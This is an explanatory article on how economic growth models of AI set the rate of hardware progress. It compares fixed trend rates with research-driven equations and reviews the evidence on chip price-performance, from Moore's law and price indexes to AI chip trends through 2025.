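# Hardware progress as a growth parameter in economic models of compute-driven growth

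## Why growth models need a number for hardware progress

Economists who study how artificial intelligence might change economic growth often start from compute, the amount of calculation available to an economy. That amount depends on how much is spent on chips and how much calculation each dollar buys. Calculation per dollar has risen enormously over half a century, and anyone modelling growth decades ahead has to assume how it will rise in the future. Modellers enter this assumption as a parameter, a number they must supply before the model can produce a forecast.

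The unit of compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Training and running modern AI systems takes huge numbers of FLOP, and AI chips are processors that perform very many at once. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a simulation model of AI and the world economy, calculates the compute per dollar for the Nvidia H100, the leading chip for AI training when the paper came out. An H100 cost about $30,000 and performed around 10^15 FLOP per second. A year has roughly 3 × 10^7 seconds, so one chip could perform about 3 × 10^22 FLOP a year. Dividing by the price gives 10^18 FLOP a year for each dollar.

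That last figure is hardware efficiency, or price-performance, written H. It is the amount of computation that one dollar of new hardware delivers per year. The H100 figure is somewhat too high, since it assumes the chip runs at full capacity all year and leaves out the cooling, power supply and networking that a large data centre needs. However, the long-run results of growth models depend mostly on the hardware growth rate, g_H, which is the yearly rate at which H rises, and the extra costs don't affect g_H if they stay a constant share of the total.

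The best-known evidence on hardware progress is Moore's law. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, says that the number of transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip, that fit on one chip doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2010. Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, calls this "really a stylized fact", economists' term for a regularity in the data that a theory ought to explain. The doubling depended on research rather than a law of nature, and companies such as Intel, Samsung and TSMC paid for more of that research as the decades went by.

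Doubling every two years means growth of about 35% a year compounded continuously, or about 41% compounded annually. Both numbers describe the same path, but confusing them in a model produces a large error after a few decades. Moore's law describes the number of transistors on a chip, whereas H measures calculations per dollar. The two are related, but neither can be inferred directly from the other.

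### Compute in the place of labour

To see why a growth model should care about any of this, start with how economists account for output. In the standard picture an economy produces with capital (machines, buildings), labour, and technology, which makes capital and labour more productive. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, write it as

Y = F(A × K, B × L)

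where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, and A and B are the technology terms that multiply each of them. The function has constant returns to scale: double both inputs and output doubles.

An economy can turn part of its output into more machines, so capital accumulates as output grows, but it cannot turn output into more workers. Because today's machines mostly need people to work with them, adding machines alone soon leads to a shortage of labour. Sustained growth therefore has to come from technology that makes each worker more productive. In the developed world, this technology has improved at about 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution.

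AI could remove this bottleneck. Trammell and Korinek show that in the extreme case, where machines can do anything workers do, the production function becomes a simple sum, Y = A × K + B × L. More capital then provides proportionally more of the input that used to be scarce, so output can grow exponentially through capital accumulation even if technology doesn't improve. If A also rises, so that each machine can build more machines per year than the last generation could, the growth rate itself rises.

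Compute is the kind of capital that most plausibly fills this role, and Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out the long run of such an economy. Restrepo assumes that computers can do all economically valuable work, given enough compute, and that compute keeps expanding. The paper distinguishes "bottleneck" work, which must expand if the economy is to keep growing, from work that can stay at a fixed quantity. Eventually compute performs every kind of bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside, and from then on output grows at the same rate as compute. The growth rate a modeller chooses for compute therefore becomes the long-run growth rate of the economy.

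Compute grows partly because spending on chips rises and partly because chips get better. If spending and H each grow at a steady rate, the stock of compute eventually grows at the sum of the two rates (continuously compounded). Restrepo does not separate these two sources of growth. He takes the path of total compute as given, with Moore's law as part of the motivation, and so does not model who pays for the chips or the research behind them.

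How much g_H matters for output depends on how far automation has gone, which is a separate and contested assumption in these models, so the leverage may not hold in the present economy. Jones, in *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), points out that a desktop computer now gives its user 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. Tasks that computers cannot do ("weak links") limit the gains from those they can. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses historical data for key sectors of the US economy. In its preliminary estimates, the productivity of capital at the level of individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of labour, and the main benefit of automation has been to shift more tasks to the inputs that improve quickly. On this view, fast hardware progress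 helps a great deal in the tasks computers have taken over and little elsewhere.

### The law of motion for hardware

Hardware improves because people do research on it. A model that includes this needs an equation linking research to progress, and nearly everyone in this literature takes that equation from *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones, 1995). Many growth models of the time implied that a larger research effort should produce permanently faster growth, which did not fit the record of the industrialized countries. Jones kept the idea that growth comes from research but changed the equation so that the long-run growth rate depends on things usually taken as given, such as population growth. In the resulting semi-endogenous growth model, steady progress requires a research effort that keeps growing.

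Jones had the productivity of a whole economy in mind. As Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, note, researchers have since used the equation for particular technologies, including farming, medicine and computing hardware. For hardware it reads

g_H = θ × E^λ × H^(−β)

On the left is the growth rate of H at a given moment, compounded continuously. The right-hand side has four ingredients besides H itself.

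E is research effort, measured either as the number of researchers or as research spending divided by a researcher's wage. Spending is divided by the wage because a budget that rises 3% in a year when wages also rise 3% buys no additional research.

θ (theta) is a constant that converts units of effort into units of progress. It affects how fast things go, but Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* explains that it cannot change the kind of path a technology follows in the long run. The other two parameters can.

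λ (lambda), the parallelization parameter, governs what happens when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling effort doubles the growth rate at that moment. If λ is 0.5, doubling effort raises the growth rate by only 41%, because some of the new researchers duplicate what others are already doing.

β (beta) measures diminishing returns, that is, how much harder the next proportional gain becomes as the technology improves. With β at 0.2, each doubling of H cuts the growth rate that a given effort can buy by about 13%. With β at 1, each doubling cuts it in half. A β of zero would mean that the hundredth doubling costs no more research than the first. (*GATE* writes this parameter as φ. Jones also uses a φ in some papers, but there it stands for 1 − β, so the same Greek letter can carry quite different numbers.)

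From λ and β comes the ratio that the literature argues about most. Ask what it takes for H to grow at a constant rate. The right-hand side of the equation must then stay constant, which means that the boost from growing effort has to cancel exactly the drag from a rising H. The boost grows at λ times the growth rate of effort, and the drag at β times the growth rate of H. Setting them equal gives

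g_H = (λ/β) × (growth rate of effort)

and λ/β is the returns to research, r. If r is 5, effort that grows at 7% a year sustains hardware growth of 35% a year, and if r is 1 the same effort sustains only 7%.

It is often more useful to read r as the long-run effect of a permanent increase in research effort on the level of technology. Suppose research effort is permanently 1% higher than it would have been, but grows no faster. Hardware growth speeds up for a while, then falls back to its old rate as the problems get harder, and H ends up about r percent above its old path. In this framework, a bigger research programme raises the long-run level of technology, but it raises the long-run rate of progress only if the programme also keeps growing faster.

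### A fixed rate and a research response

Modellers can therefore include hardware progress in a growth model in two quite different ways, and in casual discussion people use phrases like "the rate of hardware progress" for both.

One approach is to set g_H outside the model. The modeller takes a figure from a trend, such as 35% a year, and uses it as an input, which economists call exogenous. Restrepo treats compute this way. Erdil and colleagues observe that a fixed rate is the special case of the Jones equation in which λ and β are both zero, so effort and past progress drop out of the right-hand side and only the constant θ remains.

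The other approach is to supply λ and β (along with θ and a starting point) and have the model calculate g_H from the amount of research. The modeller assumes how hardware progress responds to research, and the growth rate follows from that. *GATE* takes this approach for hardware.

A modeller cannot tell from a steady trend alone which description is correct. Chip density grew 35% a year for four decades. A fixed rate would produce that trend, but so would the Jones equation if research effort grew at the right steady pace, and effort on chips did grow a great deal over those decades. The two descriptions imply different rates of progress only when effort departs from its old path.

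So suppose it does. Hardware efficiency has been growing at 35% a year, compounded continuously, and then research effort stops growing. Nobody is dismissed: the same number of researchers carries on at the same level of effort, year after year. For the research response take β = 0.2, the value that Jones reports for Moore's law. (λ plays no part here, since effort no longer changes.)

With a fixed rate nothing happens. H goes on growing at 35%, because research does not appear in the equation. In the Jones equation the drag from a rising H continues while the boost from growing effort has gone, and solving it gives

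g_H after t years = 35% / (1 + 0.2 × 0.35 × t)

| Years after effort stops growing | Fixed rate: g_H | Fixed rate: H (start = 1) | Research response: g_H | Research response: H (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 1 | 35% | 1 |
| 5 | 35% | 5.8 | 26% | 4.5 |
| 10 | 35% | 33 | 21% | 14 |
| 20 | 35% | about 1,100 | 15% | 80 |
| 30 | 35% | about 36,000 | 11% | 286 |

After five years the two versions differ by less than a third, which is well within the range of existing disagreement. After twenty years the fixed rate gives almost fourteen times as much compute per dollar as the other version, and after thirty years more than a hundred times as much. A short-term forecaster can probably use either version, but someone modelling the middle of the century has to choose between them.

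The modelled growth rate halves in about 14 years despite the small β, by which time H has risen 32-fold. H keeps rising without limit after that, but ever more slowly in proportional terms. Jones calculates, also for β = 0.2, that an economy whose productivity grows at 2% a year would need 203 years to get halfway to a long-run rate of 1%. The set-ups differ, since research keeps growing in Jones's, but most of the gap arises because hardware improves faster. Diminishing returns in the equation depend on how far a technology has advanced, and hardware improving at 35% a year advances as far in two years as productivity growing at 2% does in 35.

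A β of 1 would slow growth much more. The growth rate would halve in under three years, and H would rise only eightfold in twenty years. If β were zero and effort stayed flat, the results would match the fixed-rate columns exactly.

The two models also differ when research effort rises suddenly. Suppose a government or a boom in AI investment doubles effort on the same steady path, with λ = 1, β = 0.2 and effort growing at 7% a year. In a model with a fixed rate, hardware progress does not change. In the Jones equation, g_H jumps to 70% and then drifts back toward 35%, and H eventually reaches 32 times the level it would have had on its old path.

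This case is why AI modellers use the more demanding version, in which g_H depends on research effort. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) studies economies in which higher output pays for more research and AI does part of the research itself. Both effects work by changing research effort, so a modeller who fixes g_H from outside the model rules out any feedback through hardware progress by assumption.

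The fixed rate is easier to estimate because it requires only a single series of prices and performance. Estimating how progress responds to research also requires a history of research effort, and it is often unclear whose effort to count.

Whichever version a modeller picks, they must decide which number is right and whether it will stay right. For a fixed rate, the first question is which trend to measure, over which years and for which chips. For a research response, it is whether λ and β, which nobody observes directly, can be estimated from the history of an industry. On the second question, past data can at best establish what g_H or r used to be, while the models apply them to later decades, when the chips, the people (or machines) designing them and the remaining room for improvement may all be different.

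## From transistor density to dollars: what is measured and how it becomes a yearly rate

Anyone who wants a fixed rate of hardware progress must first decide what to measure. Engineers and economists use four main measures, which have all improved for decades but at different speeds.

Transistor density is the number of transistors per square millimetre of chip. Moore's law is usually stated in terms of the number per chip, which can rise simply because manufacturers make larger chips. Both measures count transistors, so researchers can trace them back to 1971 without knowing what any chip cost.

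Operations per second per dollar is a chip's speed divided by its price. Multiplying it by the number of seconds in a year, a constant, gives H, the hardware efficiency used in growth models, so both measures grow at the same rate.

Energy efficiency, measured in operations per joule, has improved more slowly than price-performance in the chips researchers use for machine learning. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* gives doubling times of 3.0 years for energy efficiency and 2.1 years for calculation per dollar. Energy efficiency affects the electricity bill, which is small compared with the price of a current AI chip. According to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), an Nvidia H100 performs up to 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule. It draws about 700 watts at full speed. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, which *GATE* takes as today's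 price, the electricity to run it for a year costs about $600, while the chip itself costs $30,000 or more.

A quality-adjusted price index tracks the price of a fixed amount of performance. If a new chip sells for the same price as the old one and does twice the work, the index should fall by half. In principle the index is the inverse of operations per dollar, but whoever compiles it has to decide what counts as quality. Statistical agencies often use hedonic regression, which estimates what buyers pay for each feature of a product. William Nordhaus, the economist who built the best-known long series on the cost of computation, rejected that method. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) explains that he objected to its fixed list of features, because the features that make a computer fast change over time. Economists still disagree about how well the official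 indexes capture progress in microprocessors.

### Why density can double while price-performance does not

A short piece of accounting connects density to dollars. For one square millimetre of chip,

operations per second per dollar = D × u × f / P

where D is the number of transistors, u is the number of operations each transistor contributes per tick of the chip's clock, f is the number of ticks per second, and P is the price the buyer pays per square millimetre. With continuous compounding, growth rates add up, so the growth rate of H is the growth of D plus that of u plus that of f, minus that of P. Moore's law describes only D.

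Clock speed, f, used to rise along with density. As transistors shrank, they needed less power, so engineers could double the number on a chip without making it hotter (Dennard scaling). Coyle and Hampton place the end of Dennard scaling around 2004, and clock speeds stalled soon afterwards because chips could not shed the heat. Manufacturers then used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on each chip. More cores help with work that splits into parallel pieces but do little for a single task. In the benchmark scores that Coyle and Hampton collected, improvement on single tasks slowed after about 2005, while the number of tasks a machine could finish in a given time kept rising at roughly the old rate for another decade.

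Designers can also raise u. AI chips contain tensor cores, circuits built for the matrix arithmetic in neural networks, which perform more useful operations with the same silicon. Epoch AI estimates that raw operations per second grow around 20% a year for GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI work), with further gains from tensor cores and shorter number formats. Price-performance in AI can therefore sometimes grow faster than density, at least while specialization still yields gains.

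The price per square millimetre covers more than silicon. Manufacturers cut chips from a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and finer transistors need more processing steps and more expensive machines, so a denser wafer generally costs more. The buyer of an AI chip also pays for the memory beside the processor, for packaging (joining the parts into one module), and for the seller's profit. If the seller's margin rises from 50% to 75% of the price while costs stay the same, the price doubles, which cancels the gain from a doubling of density.

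Suppose density grows at 35% a year, compounded continuously, while u and f stay flat and the price per square millimetre rises at 10%. Then H grows at 25% and doubles in 2.8 years, instead of two at a constant price. AI chip prices have risen in practice too. Epoch AI finds that Nvidia's GB300 has about 200 times the performance of its 2016 P100 at 5.5 times the price after inflation, or about 37 times the performance per dollar.

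Memory also limits a chip's usable speed, because a processor does no arithmetic while it waits for data. Memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic speed, which engineers call the memory wall. But counting only arithmetic can understate progress when designers work on this bottleneck. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page for November 2026 lists an estimate that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, on an index that accounts for memory and chip-to-chip communication. Computing capacity measured in 8-bit operations grew only 2.6-fold.

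### Turning a trend into a growth rate

Technologists usually state a trend as a doubling time. If the doubling time is T years, then

annual rate = 2^(1/T) − 1

continuous rate = ln 2 / T

and to go from one to the other, continuous rate = ln(1 + annual rate). With T equal to 2, they give the two figures for Moore's law, 41% and 35%. A price index showing the same progress falls by 29% a year, because each calculation costs 1/1.414 of what it did the year before.

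Forecasters also use orders of magnitude per year, where one order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Doubling every two years is 0.15 orders of magnitude a year, and multiplying by 2.3 converts this to a continuous growth rate. Orders of magnitude are easy to confuse with ordinary percentages. Coyle and Hampton report that the cost of computing on CPUs (central processing units, the general-purpose chips in ordinary computers) fell by an average of 19.5% a year between 2000 and 2005, but their percentages are hundredths of an order of magnitude, so a dollar bought about 57% more computation each year.

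Growth models take their hardware rates from different measures and compound them differently. The density figure comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020), which uses it to estimate the returns to hardware research. *GATE* starts from 27.5% in a continuous-time equation. Davidson and colleagues take 37% from Epoch AI's page of current trends. The table also includes Epoch AI's study of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 because its result is very close to *GATE*'s.

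| Source | Measure | Period | Stated as | Annual | Continuous | Multiple after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues | Transistor density | Early 1970s to mid-2010s | 35%, continuous | 42% | 35% | 33 |
| *GATE* | FLOP per year per dollar | Start of simulation, 2025 | 27.5%, continuous | 32% | 27.5% | 16 |
| Davidson and colleagues | Price-performance of AI hardware | Recent trend | 37%, annual | 37% | 31% | 23 |
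| Epoch AI | 32-bit operations per second per dollar, 470 GPUs | 2006–2021 | Doubling in 2.46 years | 33% | 28% | 17 |

Density grew faster when both figures are expressed as annual rates, at 42% against 37%, even though its stated rate was only 35%. Entering *GATE*'s 27.5% into a spreadsheet as an annual rate would give an 11-fold rise in ten years, but the model's own equation gives almost 16-fold if that rate is held fixed.

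Modest differences between yearly rates matter even when the compounding is right. At 37% a year, H grows by a factor of about 23 in ten years and 540 in twenty. At 49%, the rate Epoch AI found for AI chips sold between 2023 and 2025, it grows by a factor of about 54 in ten years and 2,900 in twenty. In a model where output depends heavily on compute, the choice between two defensible trends can therefore affect the forecast more than many of the economic assumptions do.

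### A starting value from one chip

A model also needs a starting value for H. *GATE* defaults to 10^18 operations per year per dollar, based on a $30,000 H100 running at peak speed. Its appendix uses a price of $40,000 instead, which gives 7.9 × 10^17 and also rounds to 10^18. Users can choose any value from 10^17 to 10^19.

The range of starting levels is wide, but an error in the starting level matters less than the same proportional error in the growth rate. At 27.5% a year, compounded continuously, H rises tenfold in 8.4 years, so a model whose starting value is ten times too high reaches each later level of H about eight years too early. If chips reach only half their peak speed, H reaches each level one doubling time later, or about two and a half years. These shifts stay the same size however far ahead the model runs, as long as the growth rate is fixed, whereas the effect of an error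 in the growth rate increases over time.

### Choices inside a published rate

Published rates of progress for the same chips can differ partly because of the number format used. Computers store numbers in a fixed number of bits, such as 32 or 16, and a chip can usually do more operations per second on shorter, less precise numbers. AI developers have been moving to shorter formats as chipmakers optimize hardware for them. Using 16-bit operations throughout, Rahman found in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* that the speed of AI chips rose 36% a year, with a similar trend for 32-bit operations. Comparing an old chip's 32-bit speed with a new chip's 16-bit speed would add the gain from switching formats to the trend, and that gain cannot continue indefinitely because developers can only shorten their numbers so far.

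Some earlier estimates vary widely with the number format. Among those that Epoch AI compiled, Bergal (2019) found that GPU price-performance doubled every 4.4 years in 32-bit operations (17% a year), every 3.0 years in 16-bit operations (26%), and every 1.8 years in 16-bit operations that combine a multiplication and an addition in one step (47%). Epoch AI distrusts the fastest of these estimates because it rests on nine data points, and its own larger dataset shows no significant difference between 32-bit and 16-bit trends. For the 49% figure for 2023 to 2025, Epoch AI used a different unit. It multiplied each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in the format, so a chip that does twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones gets the same score for both.

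The price can be that of buying a chip or of renting one. Nordhaus calculated the annual cost of computers as if their owners rented them, assuming 10% a year in real interest, 10% in depreciation, and 2,000 hours of use a year. Applied to a $30,000 H100, his method gives an annual cost of $6,000 and about 7 × 10^21 operations, or 1.2 × 10^18 operations per dollar. *GATE*'s number is similar only by coincidence, because it measures operations per year per dollar of purchase price rather than operations per dollar of annual cost. Both methods give the same growth rate if interest, depreciation and hours of use stay constant.

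Rental prices also reflect competition. Coyle and Hampton tracked the price of renting computers from Amazon's cloud service in the UK, adjusted for inflation and performance, and found that it fell fastest around late 2013, when new firms entered the market. Users got more computation for their money, but a modeller who treated that fall as technical progress would expect it to continue. Purchase prices have a similar problem when a company develops chips mainly for its own use. Epoch AI prices Google's in-house AI chips, called TPUs, at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while its prices for Nvidia's chips include Nvidia's profit. This is partly why a dollar spent on the TPU v6e appears to buy almost six times as much performance as one spent on an H100.

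A chip also needs other equipment to work. For one comparison of leading hardware, Epoch AI divided the price of a complete eight-GPU Nvidia server by eight, so the price of each chip includes its share of the server and the connections. Power supply and cooling for the building are further costs. If these costs grow more slowly than chip prices, performance per dollar improves faster for the whole data centre than for the bare chip. If they grow faster, it improves more slowly.

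Nearly all published series use peak speed, which Epoch AI takes from manufacturers' datasheets. Peak speed overstates the speed users get, but it distorts the growth rate only if the share of the peak they achieve changes over time. An online forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, compares large AI training runs over six years and finds that this share varied by less than a factor of two. This evidence is thin and concerns only training, but it suggests that peak speed is a reasonable guide to the trend. Even so, a one-off doubling in the share achieved would add about 12 percentage points a year to a continuous growth rate measured over six years.

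The growth rate also depends on how prices are adjusted for inflation. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* uses the US consumer price index, on the grounds that no index exists for AI-specific goods and that consumer prices at least show what else the money could have bought. This suits a growth model quite well, since the model's dollars stand for units of general output. Epoch AI's server comparison instead uses a producer price index for the data industry. An industry index is riskier because if it falls as computing gets cheaper, adjusting by it removes part of the progress the model is supposed to include. Over short periods, the adjustment makes a fairly small difference. Without it, the 49% growth rate for 2023 to 2025 would be 45%.

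The choice of chips probably matters more. In Epoch AI's data, price-performance doubled every 2.46 years across all 470 GPUs, every 2.07 years among 26 that AI researchers commonly used, and every 2.95 years among those with the best price-performance in each month. The faster trend for the AI researchers' chips may partly reflect laboratories buying better GPUs as their budgets grew, rather than progress in hardware. The 95% confidence interval for that trend's doubling time is also wide, from 1.54 to 3.13 years, which implies that price-performance would multiply by between 9 and 90 over ten years.

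### The long record of the cost of computation

The longest series start with calculation by hand. Epoch AI summarizes Nordhaus's 2001 estimates as a doubling of computation per dollar every 1.6 years, or about 54% growth a year. AI Impacts found a doubling time of 2.3 years for CPUs since 1940, or about 35% a year. Estimates differ partly because they use different units of performance. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) found a doubling time of 1.7 years when they counted instructions per second and 2.3 years when they counted floating-point operations.

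Coyle and Hampton, at the Bennett Institute for Public Policy in Cambridge, extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022. For CPUs, they matched inflation-adjusted chip prices to scores from an industry-standard set of benchmarks, which time computers on real applications. For GPUs, they used Epoch AI's data and peak speeds. They then fitted trend lines whose slopes could change in 2005 and 2015. The results below are converted from orders of magnitude into ordinary annual growth rates.

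| Growth in computation per dollar, per year | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU, average of four benchmarks | 57% | 23% | 3% |
| CPU, integer arithmetic, many tasks at once | 80% | 29% | 12% |
| CPU, floating-point arithmetic, one task at a time | 43% | 21% | −13% |
| GPU | no data | 39% (from 2006) | 21% |
| Implied by the official US semiconductor price index | 6% | 5% | 3% |

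The figures vary far more across these rows and columns than across the models in the earlier table. Between 2015 and 2022, a dollar bought 12% more computation each year on one CPU benchmark and 13% less on another. Coyle and Hampton suggest that shortages after the pandemic and demand for chips with good floating-point performance, for uses such as AI, may have pushed up prices. The benchmarks also mostly cover high-end servers, so the CPU rows may not describe the computers most people buy.

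A single rate for all computing also depends on how much of it happens on each type of chip. Coyle and Hampton had no data on this, so they tried several assumptions about the mix of CPUs and GPUs. Computation per dollar grew about 4% a year from 2015 to 2022 if GPUs reached a weight of 5% by the end of the period, and 21% a year if they reached 50%. The GPU trend is more relevant to a model of AI, but a modeller who wants the effect of computing on the whole economy would need to know the mix.

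The estimated growth rate depends on the period chosen, even when the chips and the measure stay the same. Epoch AI fitted a single trend to its 470 GPUs and got growth of 33% a year. Coyle and Hampton used the same data but allowed the trend to change in 2015, and got 39% a year before then and 21% after. Someone setting up a growth model in late 2023 could have cited either source. Over ten years, growth of 33% a year multiplies H by about 17, while 21% multiplies it by between 6 and 7.

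## Whether hardware progress has been steady

A fixed hardware growth rate describes the past accurately only if progress has been roughly steady. Long-run averages can hide changes of pace. Economists were debating a slowdown well before AI chips became a large market. That debate was about ordinary processors, but it matters for any growth model that takes its hardware rate from Moore's law.

### How Moore's law slowed

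Chipmakers improve their factories in steps called technology nodes, and *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm 2021) explains how these steps made transistors cheaper. Each new node shortened the smallest feature on a chip by about 30%, which halved the area of a transistor. If the cost of processing a given area of silicon stayed the same, each transistor cost half as much. New nodes arrived about every three years until the mid-1990s, so the cost of a transistor should have fallen by 21% a year. They then arrived every two years, which implies a fall of almost 30% a year. After 2014, Intel needed about five years to reach its next node, so even this simple account of Moore's law includes at least three different rates of progress.

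Chip manufacturers used to offset the higher cost of each new node by switching to larger wafers. The last switch came around 2002, and the one the industry had expected for 2012 had still not happened by 2020. According to figures Intel gave its shareholders in 2015, the cost of processing a square millimetre of silicon rose 2.5-fold between 2002 and 2014, but transistors shrank fast enough that each one still got 14% to 22% cheaper every year.

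Companies that paid others to make their chips reported worse results. Nvidia and AMD complained publicly that their manufacturing costs were no longer falling as they used to. They skipped the node that arrived around 2012 and waited five years before moving their graphics chips to a new one. Memory prices stopped falling at about the same time. In the Bank of Korea's export index, the price of DRAM, the standard working memory in computers, fell 38% a year from 2005 to 2011 and then rose 2% a year until 2016.

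Buyers also got faster chips at no extra cost until Dennard scaling ended around 2004. Using benchmark scores for Intel's desktop processors, Flamm finds that speed on single tasks grew by about 60% a year in the late 1990s and by about 33% a year from 2000 to 2004. From 2005 to 2016, it grew by 17% a year in integer arithmetic and 25% a year in floating-point arithmetic.

Intel was the main company to maintain that Moore's law continued as before, but it gave investors two incompatible histories of its costs. In 2012 it reported that the cost of a transistor had fallen about 30% a year in the mid-2000s and 18% a year after that. In 2015 it restated the earlier declines as 12% to 18% a year, which made the decline appear to accelerate at the latest node. Flamm thinks that Intel had probably switched from measuring transistors on finished chips to a theoretical measure of their size. Intel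 also projected that the cost would fall 21% a year for its next node. That node arrived two years late, which reduces the figure to under 10% even if the projected cost was right.

Intel may still have done better than its rivals because of its size. Making a chip requires a set of masks, the stencils that pattern the silicon. A set cost less than $1 million in 2001 and $10 million to $18 million at the 2014 node. Intel could spread that cost over hundreds of millions of processors, far more than a company with a small order. The cost of a transistor at a given node therefore depends on how many chips the buyer orders, and AI chips have since moved from low volume toward high volume.

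### Two price indexes for the same processors

*How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2017) makes the opposing case. It tries to explain why the official US producer price index showed microprocessor prices barely falling after 2009, even though processors kept improving and the average list price of Intel's new desktop models was dropping by 11% a year.

Their explanation is that Intel changed how it set list prices. In 2000 and 2001, Intel cut the price of every desktop processor within a year of its introduction. From 2010 to 2012, it did so for only about a fifth. The official index appears to follow the price of each model from one period to the next. If a model's price never changes, such an index records no progress, even when the next model offers far more performance for the same money.

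Byrne and colleagues instead compared different models, using hedonic regression to adjust for quality. They took Intel's list prices for 177 desktop processors introduced between 2000 and 2013, using only prices from each processor's first year on sale. They measured quality by each processor's score on an industry-standard set of benchmarks. Flamm worked from the same kind of price list but included every desktop processor, at every age. He measured quality by technical features such as clock speed, number of cores and memory size.

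| Yearly fall in quality-adjusted price | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrne and colleagues: benchmark scores, first-year prices | 42% | 46% | 42% |
| Byrne and colleagues: benchmark scores, all prices | 40% | 42% | 27% |
| Byrne and colleagues: technical features, first-year prices | 41% | 18% | 14% |
| Flamm: technical features, all prices* | 50% | 27% | 7% |
| Official producer price index | 48% | 26% | 6% |

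*Combined from Flamm's shorter periods, which run from December 2001 to April 2004, to January 2009 and to July 2014.

Most of the disagreement is about how to measure quality. When Byrne and colleagues replaced benchmark scores with technical features, their estimate of how fast prices fell from 2009 to 2013 dropped from 42% to 14%. They argue that features miss much of the progress because Intel stopped raising clock speeds and improved its designs in other ways. Flamm replies that features affect what a chip costs to make as well as how fast it runs, so leaving them out biases the result. In a simulated market where the true price fell by $10, a regression that controlled only for speed estimated a fall of $75. He also cites work by Sawyer and So, who added technical features to the benchmark scores and found much slower price declines. Byrne and colleagues tried that combination too and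 got unstable results.

The choice of prices matters less, though it is not trivial. Byrne and colleagues suspected that Intel gave large customers growing discounts on older chips, which would not appear in its list prices. Flamm checked online retail prices for 163 processors and found no change after 2006 in how they followed list prices. This is some evidence against hidden discounts, but retail prices are a poor guide to what the largest computer makers paid.

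Flamm's index has its own weakness as a measure of technology. His regressions compare prices from one month to the next and give each chip design a separate baseline price. When a new design offers more performance for the same money, the gain is included in that design's baseline and the index hardly moves. Flamm's index is therefore almost identical to the official index in the table.

The 42% figure can't be used directly in a growth model either. If prices were proportional to performance, a 42% fall in price would mean 72% more computation per dollar each year. But in the regressions for 2009 to 2013, a processor that scored 1% higher cost at least 2.5% more. Fast chips carried a large premium, which shrank quickly as newer models arrived, so the price of a given level of performance fell faster than performance per dollar rose. Byrne and colleagues also report a simpler measure, new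 processors' scores on many tasks at once, which rose 29% a year after 2004. Together with the 11% fall in list prices, that gives about 45% more performance per dollar. Coyle and Hampton's estimate for 2005 to 2015, mostly from server processors, was 29% on similar tests.

Progress in ordinary processors had therefore slowed by the 2010s but was far from stopping. Even in the figures that Byrne and colleagues use, growth in raw performance slowed from 60% a year in the 1990s to 41% and then 29%.

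Changes in profit margins make the turning points look sharper than they were. Aizcorbe (2002), in *Why Are Semiconductor Prices Falling So Fast?*, found that Intel's markups on microprocessors shrank substantially during the 1990s, so part of that decade's steep price fall came from lower markups rather than better technology. After 2010 Intel set out to raise its margins again. Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel warn against inferring the pace of technology from chip prices "even over moderately long periods".

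### AI chips since 2023

Epoch AI estimated how much performance buyers got for their money from 24 models of AI chip sold between 2023 and 2025. For each quarter, it divided the total computing performance of the chips sold by the total spent on them, in constant dollars. Performance per dollar grew by 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%.

Dividing total performance by total spending weights each chip by its share of spending. Google's TPU v6e appears far cheaper per unit of performance than an H100, but it hardly affects the average because it accounted for under 3% of spending in the last quarter of 2025. This weighting is sensible for a growth model because it measures the performance that buyers actually got for their money. However, the average can rise when buyers change suppliers, even if no chip improves. This may be happening now, as Epoch AI reports that shipments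 of Google's chips, measured in computing power, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

Performance per dollar grew very unevenly over the three years. It rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, while the H100 and the similar H200 made up around 70% of spending. It then roughly doubled each year as spending shifted to Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, which made up almost 80% of spending by the last quarter of 2025.

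The 49% figure therefore depends largely on a single change of hardware generation. Its confidence interval measures how far the twelve quarters scatter around a trend line, not the uncertainty about whether the next generation will arrive on time or bring as large an improvement. The estimate also depends on the method of averaging: a trend line through all twelve quarters gives 49% a year, while the 2.5-fold rise in performance per dollar from the first quarter to the last is about 40% a year.

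Some of the growth came from lower prices rather than new technology. An H100 bought at the end of 2025 gave 25% more performance per dollar than one bought in early 2023, because Nvidia's price fell from about $30,000 to $26,000 and inflation reduced the real cost further. For most other chips, Epoch AI used one price throughout, so it would miss similar cuts. It also counted chips when they were sold, though some were not yet running.

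The trend is slower over a longer period. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, performance per dollar has grown 32% a year since the early 2010s, doubling about every 2.5 years. Blackwell continues that pattern, so the surge after mid-2024 looks more like a normal generational improvement, concentrated in the months when buyers switched, than a lasting acceleration.

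### Where the gains came from

Whether the trend can continue depends partly on its sources. Epoch AI names better chip designs, denser transistors and less precise arithmetic as the most important in recent years.

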